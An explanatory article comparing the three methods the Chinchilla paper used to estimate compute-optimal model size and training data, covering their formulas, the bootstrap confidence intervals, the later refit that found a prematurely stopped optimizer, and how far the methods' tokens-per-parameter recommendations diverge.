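# Agreement and disagreement among the three Chinchilla scaling-law estimation methods

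## The question the three methods were meant to answer

The Chinchilla scaling laws are estimates of how large a language model should be, and how much text it should train on, for a given training budget. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published them in March 2022. They are named after Chinchilla, the model the team built to test them. The team made the estimates by three methods and reported that all three gave similar results. Two years later, researchers at the institute Epoch AI refitted the third method and found that its published numbers came from a calculation that had stopped too early. Part of the agreement that had reassured readers therefore rested on a faulty fit, so the case is useful for examining how much confidence agreement between methods should add.

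### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time. A token is a whole word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text for training that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, a trillion tokens is roughly 700 billion words.

At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its *loss* (L) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical p of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because ordinary writing is partly unpredictable.

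The *parameters* (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count serves as the measure of its size. D stands for the number of tokens the model trains on. *Compute* (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations or FLOPs. It follows from the other two. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, another 4N. Over a whole training run this gives

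C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute, approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens, was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla paper, compares this approximation with a fuller count of operations for six smaller models, and the two estimates agree to within 10%.

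For a fixed C, the formula also fixes the product of N and D, so a laboratory that doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of training text. A huge model trained on very little text does badly, and so does a tiny model trained on a great deal. The *compute-optimal* division is the one between these extremes that gives the lowest loss. The three Chinchilla methods were meant to find this division for any given C, written as N_opt(C) and D_opt(C). Laboratories can seldom afford to train their largest models more than once, so they have to estimate the best division by extrapolating from smaller runs.

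### Power laws and what the exponents recommend

The extrapolation relies on power laws, which have the form y = k × x^p, where k is a constant and p is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log k + p log x, so a power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope p. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that when data is plentiful, loss falls as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%.

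Two power laws describe how to divide a budget, N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, where a and b are called the *allocation exponents*. Because N times D has to grow in proportion to C, a and b add up to 1, so it is enough to report a.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times more compute. If a = 0.73, the best model is 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times larger and needs only 1.9 times more text. If a = 0.50, both the model and the text should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The difference grows quickly with compute. Suppose 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens are optimal for one compute budget, and the budget then grows a thousandfold. With a = 0.73, the next model should have about 155 billion parameters and train on 130 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. With a = 0.50, it should have about 32 billion parameters and train on 630 billion tokens, still 20 tokens per parameter.

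The exponent a gives only the slope of the line, and the line's height depends on the constant k. Two methods can give the same a but different model sizes at every budget, so a comparison has to include the recommended sizes as well as the exponents.

### The earlier estimate and the models it encouraged

The standing estimate before Chinchilla was 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues obtained from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They recommended roughly five times the model size and twice the data for every tenfold increase in compute, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

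Developers acted on the Kaplan analysis. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, cites it as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind did much the same a year later with Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of six models, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, all trained on 300 billion tokens.

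Kaplan and colleagues also gave a formula for the amount of training data, which gives a little over 300 billion tokens for Gopher's compute budget. Gopher's balance of model size and data was therefore about right by the best estimate available in 2021, although the model was four times too large by the Chinchilla estimate.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND), FLOPs |
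|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The DeepMind team treats the compute budgets of Gopher and Chinchilla as equal. The budgets differ in the last column because 6ND is an approximation and the published sizes are rounded.

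### From the claim of agreement to the refit

The Chinchilla paper, which Hoffmann and colleagues submitted in March 2022, analyzed the losses of more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, in three ways. Approach 1 takes the lowest points of the training curves, Approach 2 compares models of different sizes at equal compute, and Approach 3 fits a formula for the loss. The paper reported that all three gave comparable predictions, with model size and data growing in roughly equal proportion, and that Chinchilla, trained on Gopher's compute budget, beat Gopher on nearly every task. The team's post that April, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), described existing models as "far too large for their compute budget". In April 2024, *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You, 2024) refit Approach 3 using data points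 recovered from one of the original paper's figures. It found that the original fit matched those points poorly, had implausibly narrow confidence intervals, and contradicted the other two approaches on how many tokens to use per parameter. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the optimizer had stopped before reaching the best-fitting values. The corrected fit gives around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Approaches 1 and 2. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) examined why an earlier study had found that optimal model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, rather than Chinchilla's 0.50, and traced the gap to three details of how that study trained its models and counted their compute. In March 2026, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the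 second method also has a systematic bias.

### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Whether two estimates agree depends on how much each could vary by chance. Suppose one method gives a = 0.50 and another gives a = 0.45. These are compatible if each has an uncertainty of ±0.05, but if the uncertainty is ±0.001, they contradict each other and something other than chance must explain the gap. A mistake in the stated uncertainty can therefore undermine a claim of agreement as much as a mistake in the estimate.

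Researchers usually state that uncertainty as a *confidence interval*, and both Chinchilla teams used 80% intervals. If many teams repeated the study with fresh training runs and each computed an 80% interval for a, about 80% of those intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 80% describes the long series of intervals, so it is a mistake to read any single interval as having an 80% chance of containing the true value. They also stress that the figure holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. It is therefore not guaranteed for an interval from a program that stopped before finishing its work.

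No one repeats 400 training runs many times just to see how much the answer varies. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the *bootstrap*, which estimates that variation by reusing the one sample there is. In a simple example relayed by the statistician Cochran, a researcher has the incomes of 100 households, with an average of $29,308, and wants to know how accurate that average is. She writes each income on a slip of paper, puts the slips in a hat, draws one, notes the number and puts the slip back. After 100 draws she has a new sample, in which some households appear twice or more and others not at all, and she takes its average. She does this 250 times, and the spread of the 250 averages estimates the accuracy of the original one.

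Bootstrapping can show that an estimate is less precise than it looks. In *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, Diaconis and Efron (1983) measured the correlation between entering students' admission-test scores and undergraduate grades across 15 American law schools. The correlation was 0.776, but across 1,000 bootstrap samples, the middle 68% of the correlations ranged from 0.654 to 0.908.

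When bootstrapping a scaling law, each data point is one training run, with its N, D and final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs with replacement from the 240 they were using, refitted the formula, and repeated this 4,000 times. Each refit yields a value of a, and the spread of those values shows how uncertain a is. Hoffmann and colleagues used a variant in which they sampled 80% of their data 100 times and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results.

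The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that comes from having these particular runs and not others. If every run shares a flaw, such as a training setting that penalizes small models, every resample has it too, so the confidence interval does not widen to account for it.

### The judgement the reader has to make

Kaplan and colleagues also reported that their methods agreed. They estimated the exponent a from the best model size at each level of compute, which gave 0.73, and from an equation fitted to their training curves, which gave 0.71. Two years later, the DeepMind team estimated the exponent at about 0.5.

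Even with that history, the newer agreement still has some value, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself. Using three methods might well reveal errors that two had missed, depending on what the three have in common. Readers have to decide how much more to believe the shared answer than if the team had used only one method.

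## What each of the three methods computes

Each training run gives a model size N, a number of tokens D and a loss. The loss can be plotted as the height of a surface over N and D. Approach 1 examines this surface along lines of constant N, Approach 2 examines it along curves of constant compute, and Approach 3 fits one equation to the whole surface.

### Approach 1: the lowest points of the training curves

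A model's training curve plots its falling loss against the compute used so far. Each point measures the loss of a model with N parameters after C operations, when it has processed about C/(6N) tokens. Small models use less compute per token, so their curves drop early and then flatten, while the curves of large models drop later and end lower. When all the curves are plotted together, the lowest curve at any compute value belongs to the best model size for that value.

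The learning rate complicates this. It sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers lower it during a run: large steps make fast early progress, and small steps let the model settle. The DeepMind team used a cosine schedule, which takes the rate from its maximum down to a tenth of that over a planned length of T tokens. After t tokens the rate is

maximum × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt/T))].

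Much of the improvement in loss comes late in training, as the learning rate falls. A run halfway through a long schedule therefore has a higher loss than a run of the same size whose schedule ends at that point, and comparing the two would make short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues tested schedules from one to five times as long as the actual training and found clearly worse losses when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the training. To avoid this problem, they trained every model size on four schedules of different lengths.

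The procedure then has four steps.

1. Choose a range of model sizes from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters. Train each size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest.
2. Smooth each training curve, since the loss jumps about from one batch of text to the next, and join its points with straight lines. Each run now has a loss at every compute value it passed through.
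3. Mark 1,500 compute values, equally spaced on a logarithmic axis. At each one, find the run with the lowest loss and write down its N and the tokens D it had processed by then.
4. Fit a straight line to log N against log C. Its slope is a. The same fit with log D gives b.

The 1,500 values come from far fewer runs. The paper's appendix lists 50 model sizes, 42 of them between 70 million and 10 billion parameters, and four runs of each makes 168. If every run had the lowest loss at some level of compute, each would supply only about nine of the 1,500 values on average, and a run that never has the lowest loss supplies none. As compute increases, the best size stays at one trained size over a stretch of neighbouring values and then jumps to another. Using 3,000 values would locate these jumps more precisely but add almost no information.

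This affects the uncertainty more than the estimate. If a run's loss was slightly low by chance, the same error affects all the neighbouring values where that run has the lowest loss. A bootstrap that resampled the 1,500 values as though they were independent would therefore give too narrow an interval. Resampling whole runs would avoid this problem.

Hoffmann and colleagues also report that every winning point lay in the last 15% of its run. By the formula above, the learning rate has by then fallen to 15% of its maximum or less. So although Approach 1 uses whole training curves, the points that determine its result come from nearly finished runs. Each run can supply winning points only over a narrow band of compute, a factor of 1/0.85 or about 1.18, so covering a tenfold range requires at least 15 different runs. The 1,500 values therefore contain information from at least that many runs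 and at most 168.

### Approach 2: equal-compute curves

The second method fixes the compute first and compares only finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues label the nine budgets 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 6 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰, 6 × 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, the largest with 16 billion parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, C ≈ 6ND gives about 33 billion tokens for a model with 500 million parameters, 17 billion for one with 1 billion, and 8 billion for one with 2 billion. Each run's learning-rate schedule ended when its tokens ran out.

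Plotting final loss against model size for one compute budget gives a U-shaped IsoFLOP ("equal FLOPs") curve, with models too small for the budget on the left and models too large on the right. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative, describes how the bottom of the U moves towards larger models as compute grows.

To find the bottom, fit a parabola in the logarithm of model size:

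loss = p × (log N)² + q × log N + r.

The parabola's lowest point is at log N = −q/(2p). In an invented example at the 10²⁰ budget, models with 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters reach losses of 2.580, 2.555 and 2.570. If log N is measured in doublings from 1 billion, the models sit at −1, 0 and 1, and the parabola through these points has p = 0.020 and q = −0.005. Its lowest point is at 0.125 doublings, or 1.09 billion parameters. If the largest model's loss were 0.4% lower, at 2.560, the lowest point would move to 1.26 billion, an increase of 16%. The estimate is this sensitive because the parabola is so flat near its lowest point. Using more model sizes at each budget averages out some of the error from individual losses.

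A parabola is a sensible choice because any smooth curve resembles one near its lowest point. Farther away, the real curve is usually lopsided, which is one source of the bias that Czech and colleagues found.

The last step fits a straight line to log N against log C for the nine best sizes, and the slope of that line is a. The method fits 29 coefficients in all, three for each of the nine parabolas and two for the line, but each fit has an exact solution and needs no search. Hoffmann and colleagues call these data points "scarcer but more representative" of fully trained models than those of Approach 1.

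The line must be extrapolated from the largest of the nine budgets, 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, to Gopher's, which the team put at 5.76 × 10²³, about 190 times more. If the line is right at the largest budget but its slope is off by 0.05, the predicted model size at Gopher's budget is off by a factor of 190^0.05, or about 1.3. Approach 1 extrapolates in the same way, so it has the same problem.

### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

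The third method has no training runs of its own. It takes the final losses from the runs behind Approaches 1 and 2 and fits a single equation to them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The five numbers E, A, B, α and β are the same for every run. The equation's three terms come from comparing three predictors of text. The first knows the true probability of every possible next token, and its loss is E, the part that no model can avoid. The second is the best possible transformer with N parameters, a transformer being the type of neural network used for all these models. It does worse than the first because its capacity is limited, and A/N^α represents that gap. The third is the model the team actually trained, which saw only D tokens and took a limited number of steps. B/D^β represents how much worse it does than the best model of its size.

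The perfect loss plus the two gaps equals the model's loss by definition. The equation's assumptions are about the form of the gaps. One is that both gaps shrink as power laws. Another, less obvious, is that the gap from limited training depends on D and not on N. It could easily depend on both, since a large model and a small one may not learn equally fast from the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues justify leaving N out with theory on how fast this type of training algorithm converges, which suggests that the rate does not depend on the number of parameters.

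In theory, the gap due to size should also shrink as 1/N^0.5 for networks with only two layers, and the gap due to data should shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5 for the training algorithm. The fitted exponents were lower, about 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D. The theory is a reason to try an equation of this form, but whether the equation holds for large transformers has to be tested against data.

The equation is certainly wrong at the extremes. It gives an infinite loss as N or D approaches zero, but a model that gave equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in Chinchilla's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 32,000, about 10.4. The alternative equation in *Practical Scaling Laws* has a maximum loss for this reason. The flaw matters little for trained models with losses between 2 and 5, but the equation describes only a limited range of N and D and can fail outside it.

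### Fitting the five numbers

For each run, the fit compares the predicted loss with the observed one through the difference of their logarithms:

r = log L(N, D) − log(observed loss).

A value of r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. The usual way to fit the five numbers is to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Squaring gives the largest errors much more weight, so a few failed runs can pull the whole fit towards them. Besiroglu and colleagues found odd runs in the data, in which some larger models at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs had losses up to 70% above those of models with similar compute.

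The team therefore used the Huber loss, which is a penalty on the errors of the fit and has nothing to do with the loss of the language models. It equals

- r²/2 when |r| is at most δ,
- δ × (|r| − δ/2) when |r| is larger than δ,

with δ = 0.001. Up to an error of 0.1% the penalty grows with the square, and beyond that it grows in proportion to the error. A run that the formula misses by 2% would contribute 0.0002 under the squared rule. Under the Huber rule it contributes 0.0000195, a tenth as much. The bigger the miss, the bigger the reduction.

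Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger values of δ made the formula fit the small-compute runs too closely and predict held-out larger runs poorly, while smaller values made no difference. They chose δ partly for how well the formula predicted the larger runs, which is sensible for extrapolating upwards but means that the fit does not treat small and large runs evenly.

A further device keeps the calculation stable. E, A and B have to be positive, and A and B can differ from E by many orders of magnitude. So the program searches over their logarithms. Writing u = log A, v = log B and w = log E, the predicted log loss becomes

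log L(N, D) = log[exp(u − α log N) + exp(v − β log D) + exp(w)].

Programmers call this operation *log-sum-exp*. Any real values of u, v and w now give positive A, B and E. A computer can also evaluate the expression without overflow by first factoring out the term with the largest exponent. The method minimises the sum, over all runs, of the Huber loss of the difference between this expression and the log of the observed loss.

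No formula gives the minimum directly, so the team used a search routine called L-BFGS. From a starting point, L-BFGS computes the direction in which the total falls fastest, estimates the curvature from its last few steps, and moves to where it estimates the minimum to be. It repeats this until the remaining slope or the latest improvement drops below a threshold, then returns the current point. In the 2022 fit, the threshold was too loose, so the search stopped before reaching the best fit.

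Searches of this kind can also end in the wrong valley. The remedy is to start from many places and keep the best result. The grid of starting points was:

| Quantity | Starting values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |
| β | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |
| log E | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 5 |
| log A | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 6 |
| log B | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 6 |

The grid has 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 6 = 4,500 starts. The team reported that the best start was not on the edge of the grid, which suggests that the grid was wide enough. In a deliberately difficult simulation by Czech and colleagues, a version of Approach 3 with one random start and no log-sum-exp misestimated *a* by as much as 296%. With multiple starts and log-sum-exp, the largest error was 44%.

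Even in the right valley the search is hard, because the valley is long and almost flat. Suppose the fit raises β by 0.02 and multiplies B by 1.58. B/D^β then stays the same at 10 billion tokens and falls by 4.5% at 100 billion, which lowers a total loss of about 2.2 by only 0.014. Very different pairs of B and β therefore predict nearly the same losses within the range of the data, and their predictions diverge only outside it. Czech and colleagues measured this on their own test surface, fitting the raw coefficients by least squares. Curvature in the steepest direction was about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times that in the flattest, and the flattest directions lay almost entirely along A and B. A search can therefore meet its stopping rule when α and β have nearly settled but A and B are still some distance from their best-fit values.

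### From the surface to the exponents

Once the five numbers are known, the best division of compute follows by calculus. Set K = C/6, so that the rule C = 6ND becomes D = K/N. Putting this into the equation leaves only N to choose:

L = E + A/N^α + B × N^β / K^β.

As N grows, the term with A falls and the term with B rises. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × N^(β−1) / K^β = 0.

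Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

This condition means that, at the best division of compute, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as training it on 1% more text. If one of the two helped more, shifting compute towards it would lower the loss.

Solving the condition for N, and then using D = K/N, gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

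So the allocation exponents are

a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The two exponents must add up to 1. The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator because a large β makes the gap due to limited data shrink quickly. A modest increase in text is then enough, so more of any new compute should go into the model.

E no longer appears, and A and B affect only G, which sets the height of the line. Errors in all three still matter, because in the fit an error in one of the five numbers can be offset by errors in the others. A wrong E usually comes with a wrong β, which gives a wrong value of a.

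The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is (C/6)^(b−a)/G². It stays constant as compute grows only if a = b, which requires α = β. A fixed rule such as 20 tokens per parameter therefore requires model size and data to grow at the same rate.

### A worked example at Gopher's budget

The paper prints rounded values, but Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise ones in comments in its source files: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. These are the faulty 2022 values, included only to show the calculation.

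The exponents are a = 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.456 and b = 0.544. For G, αA = 137.9 and βB = 117.0, a ratio of 1.178, and raising that to the power 1/0.6241 gives G = 1.30. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs makes C/6 equal to 9.6 × 10²². Then

N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.456 ≈ 40 billion parameters,

and D_opt = 9.6 × 10²² / (4.03 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. (The powers need more digits than the text shows: with a cut to 0.456, the answer drops to 39 billion.) Hoffmann and colleagues give the same 40 billion for this method.

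The surface also gives the loss for any other split of the same compute between model size and training data. The table compares the optimum with models the size of Chinchilla and Gopher.

| Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.38 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |

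Increasing the model size from 40 to 70 billion parameters, or by about three quarters, raises the predicted loss by only 0.003. Making the model seven times too large raises it by 0.04. A laboratory therefore loses little by missing the best size somewhat, but that size is hard to measure with any of the three methods, because large differences in N correspond to tiny differences in loss.

### Inputs, assumptions and results

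| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Training curves of models from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters, four schedules each | Final losses of models up to 16 billion parameters at nine compute budgets | Final losses of the runs behind Approaches 1 and 2 |
| Finds the best size by | Picking the lowest curve at each of 1,500 compute values | Taking the lowest point of a parabola at each budget | Minimising the fitted surface under C = 6ND |
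| Assumes about the loss | That some trained run is close to the best possible at each compute value | That loss is roughly a parabola in log N near its lowest point | That loss equals E + A/N^α + B/D^β for every run |
| Extrapolates by | Assuming a power law for N_opt and fitting it | Assuming a power law for N_opt and fitting it | Using the surface, which implies a power law |
| Returns | The optimal line: a, b and their constants | The optimal line: a, b and their constants | Five numbers, which give the optimal line and the loss at any N and D |

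*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a comparison of scaling methods led by the University of Freiburg, treats Approaches 1 and 2 as ways of choosing which models to train, and Approach 3 as a way of extrapolating from the available runs. On that view, an analyst could fit Approach 3's surface separately to the runs from Approach 1 and those from Approach 2, and compare the results.

The same study shows how the stronger assumptions of Approach 3 can make its predictions fail. It used statistical models, built from thousands of saved training states, to predict the results of new runs, and then tested extrapolation to 20 times the compute. For language models, both the fitted surface and a direct power law for N_opt reliably predicted the best size. For models trained on images paired with text, the surface method failed because C ≈ 6ND is a poor approximation, while the direct power law still worked. An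 analyst can replace that approximation with an exact count of operations.

Approach 3 also needs data from a wider range of training runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), a study of how to choose training runs economically, points out that tracing the lowest loss at each level of compute is a one-dimensional problem. Fitting L(N, D) requires accurate losses across many combinations of model size and data, including some that nobody would choose for a real model.

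The advantage of the surface is that it also predicts loss away from the optimal line. Suppose a laboratory wants a 20-billion-parameter model because it is cheaper to run, but wants the same loss as the 40-billion-parameter optimum in the example. With the 2022 values, the equation predicts that the smaller model would need 5.8 trillion training tokens and about 22% more training compute. Approaches 1 and 2 locate the best size for each budget but don't estimate how much worse another size would be.

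## Comparing the three published answers

Hoffmann and colleagues listed the three estimates of *a* in one column, each with an 80% interval, and interpreted them as agreeing. But the same results imply very different numbers of tokens per parameter. At Gopher's compute budget, the recommended ratio under Approach 3 is almost three times that under Approach 1, and for the largest models in the paper's projections it is more than six times as high.

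### The exponents and their intervals

| | *a* | 80% interval for *a* | *b* | 80% interval for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.50 | 0.501 to 0.512 |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.51 | 0.483 to 0.529 |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.54 | 0.542 to 0.543 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | none given | 0.27 | none given |

The three new values look nearly the same when compared with Kaplan's 0.73. They span 0.04, and the highest is still 0.23 below Kaplan's. With ten times more compute, the model becomes 2.9 times larger under Approach 3 and 3.2 times larger under Approach 1. A shift of 0.04 also looked ordinary for this kind of measurement, since repeating Approach 2 on two other datasets gave an *a* of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

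The intervals are harder to reconcile. Approach 3's interval for *a*, 0.454 to 0.455, is only 0.001 wide and overlaps neither of the others. It also excludes the method's own estimate, which is 0.4565 when calculated from the unrounded α and β. In Approach 3 the two exponents add up to exactly 1 in every resample, so if *a* lies between 0.454 and 0.455, *b* must lie between 0.545 and 0.546. The table printed in 2022 gives 0.542 to 0.543 instead. Rounding cannot account for the difference, so at least one of the two intervals is wrong.

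The width of Approach 3's interval also suggested a problem. The interval is 14 times narrower than that of Approach 1 and 72 times narrower than that of Approach 2, although all three methods used the same runs. Chance error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so a narrow interval requires a great many of them. Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, while the DeepMind team had a little over 400.

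### Testing each pair

Comparing the gap between two estimates with the gap that chance would typically produce is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and for a bell-shaped distribution an 80% interval is 2.56 standard errors wide. Dividing the published widths by 2.56 gives standard errors of 0.0055 for Approach 1, 0.028 for Approach 2 and 0.0004 for Approach 3. If the errors of two methods are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between their estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

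| Pair | Gap in *a* | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches 1 and 2 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.3 |
| Approaches 1 and 3 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 7.9 |
| Approaches 2 and 3 | 0.0335 | 0.028 | 1.2 |

The table uses the unrounded 0.4565 for Approach 3. A gap of at least 1.2 standard errors would occur by chance about one time in four, so Approaches 2 and 3 are compatible even though their intervals do not overlap. Approach 2's interval is asymmetric, and using only its shorter, lower side raises the gap to 1.5 standard errors, which is still modest. A gap of 7.9 standard errors would almost never occur by chance.

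The methods share training runs, so their errors are not independent, but this hardly affects the two comparisons that include Approach 3. In each, one standard error is so much larger than the other that it almost entirely determines the uncertainty in their difference. Even if the errors were perfectly correlated, Approaches 1 and 3 would still be more than seven standard errors apart.

There is more reason to doubt the published interval for Approach 1. The paper does not say whether a run could appear twice in one of its 80% resamples. If none could, the resamples overlap so heavily that their spread is only about half the true standard error. If the team resampled the 1,500 points on the frontier rather than the runs behind them, the interval is narrower still. The gap between Approaches 1 and 3 would fall below two standard errors only if the published standard error for Approach 1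 were less than a quarter of its true value, and the two faults together could make it that small. So the published numbers for Approaches 1 and 3 contradict each other, but we cannot tell from the table whether an estimate or an interval is wrong.

### Tokens per parameter

The paper also contains projections that are easier to interpret than exponents. A table in the main text lists nine model sizes, from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, with the compute and tokens at which each would be optimal according to Approach 1. An appendix table does the same for Approaches 2 and 3. Neither table includes the ratio of tokens to parameters, but readers can calculate it from each row.

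| Model size (parameters) | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 280 billion | 21 | 25 | 72 |
| 520 billion | 21 | 26 | 84 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

Approaches 1 and 2 give close estimates at every scale, while Approach 3's estimates start near theirs and diverge steadily as scale increases. For a model with 67 billion parameters, Approach 1 recommends 1.5 trillion training tokens and Approach 3 recommends 4.1 trillion, which takes three times the compute. The main table's caption nonetheless describes the estimates from Approaches 2 and 3 as "similar" to those from Approach 1.

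One row of the appendix table contains a misprint. For a 175-billion-parameter model, it gives Approach 3's compute as 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and its training data as 12 trillion tokens. But 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³) is 1.26 × 10²⁵, ten times the printed figure. The printed figure is also lower than the compute for the 67-billion-parameter model one row above, although the larger model is trained on more text. The token count fits the surrounding rows, so the error is almost certainly in the exponent of the compute figure, and the ratio of 69 tokens per parameter is unaffected. The main text also has a smaller mismatch, recommending 4.2 trillion tokens for a model of this size while the table for Approach 1 gives 3.7 trillion. Neither error matters much for the conclusions, but both suggest that the projections were checked less carefully than the scaling exponents.

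### Why a gap of 0.04 grows so large

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^(b−a), which is the same as C^(1−2a). A gap in *a* therefore counts twice in the ratio, because a lower *a* means both a smaller model and more text. The rows for Approach 1 imply *a* = 0.498, so the ratio grows as C^0.004, or about 1% for every tenfold increase in compute. The rows for Approach 3 imply *a* = 0.459, slightly different again from the 0.4565 that its parameters give. Its ratio grows as C^0.083, or 21% for every tenfold increase. Between the first and last rows of the Approach 3 projections, compute rises by a factor of 3.9 billion, and

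(3.9 × 10⁹)^0.083 ≈ 6.2,

which takes the ratio from 23 to 143.

The two lines meet at about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, just below the smallest of the nine budgets in Approach 2. At the largest of those budgets, 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the optimal ratio is about 35 tokens per parameter under Approach 3 and about 20 under Approach 1. The disagreement begins within the range of the training runs and grows with extrapolation.

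In the conference version by Hoffmann and colleagues, the figures mark the optimum at Gopher's budget as 67 billion parameters for Approach 1, 63 billion for Approach 2 and 40 billion for Approach 3. At a fixed budget, the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, equals C/(6N²). Approach 3's model is 1.7 times smaller than Approach 1's, so it gets about 2.8 times as many tokens per parameter, 59 compared with 21. The three lines look almost like one in the paper's opening figure because its vertical axis runs from 10 million to 1 trillion parameters, which puts 40 billion and 67 billion less than a twentieth of the height apart.

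The same conversion shows that Approach 2 alone gives only an imprecise estimate of the optimal model size. If its fitted line pivots around the middle of its nine budgets, as fitted lines roughly do, its 80% interval for *a* corresponds to 50 to 91 billion parameters at Gopher's budget, or from 39 down to 11 tokens per parameter. Approach 3's estimate of 40 billion is slightly below this range.

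The disagreement is very small in terms of loss. On the loss surface fitted in 2022, models of 40 and 70 billion parameters differ by only 0.003. When the team trained five models of 1.1 billion parameters on random subsets of the data, their final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0026, so the difference between the two sizes would be hard to detect from a single pair of runs.

A laboratory that only wants a low loss from its next run can therefore follow any of the three methods. The choice matters more if the laboratory has to collect the text or pay to run the finished model for years, because the methods' recommendations differ widely. For a trillion-parameter model, the recommended amount of training text is 21 trillion tokens under Approach 1 and 94 trillion under Approach 3.

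### How the team explained the third estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the three approaches "yield comparable predictions", that the first two were very similar, and that the third favored even smaller models at large budgets. They attributed this difference to a bend in the data combined with the way the Huber loss treats large errors.

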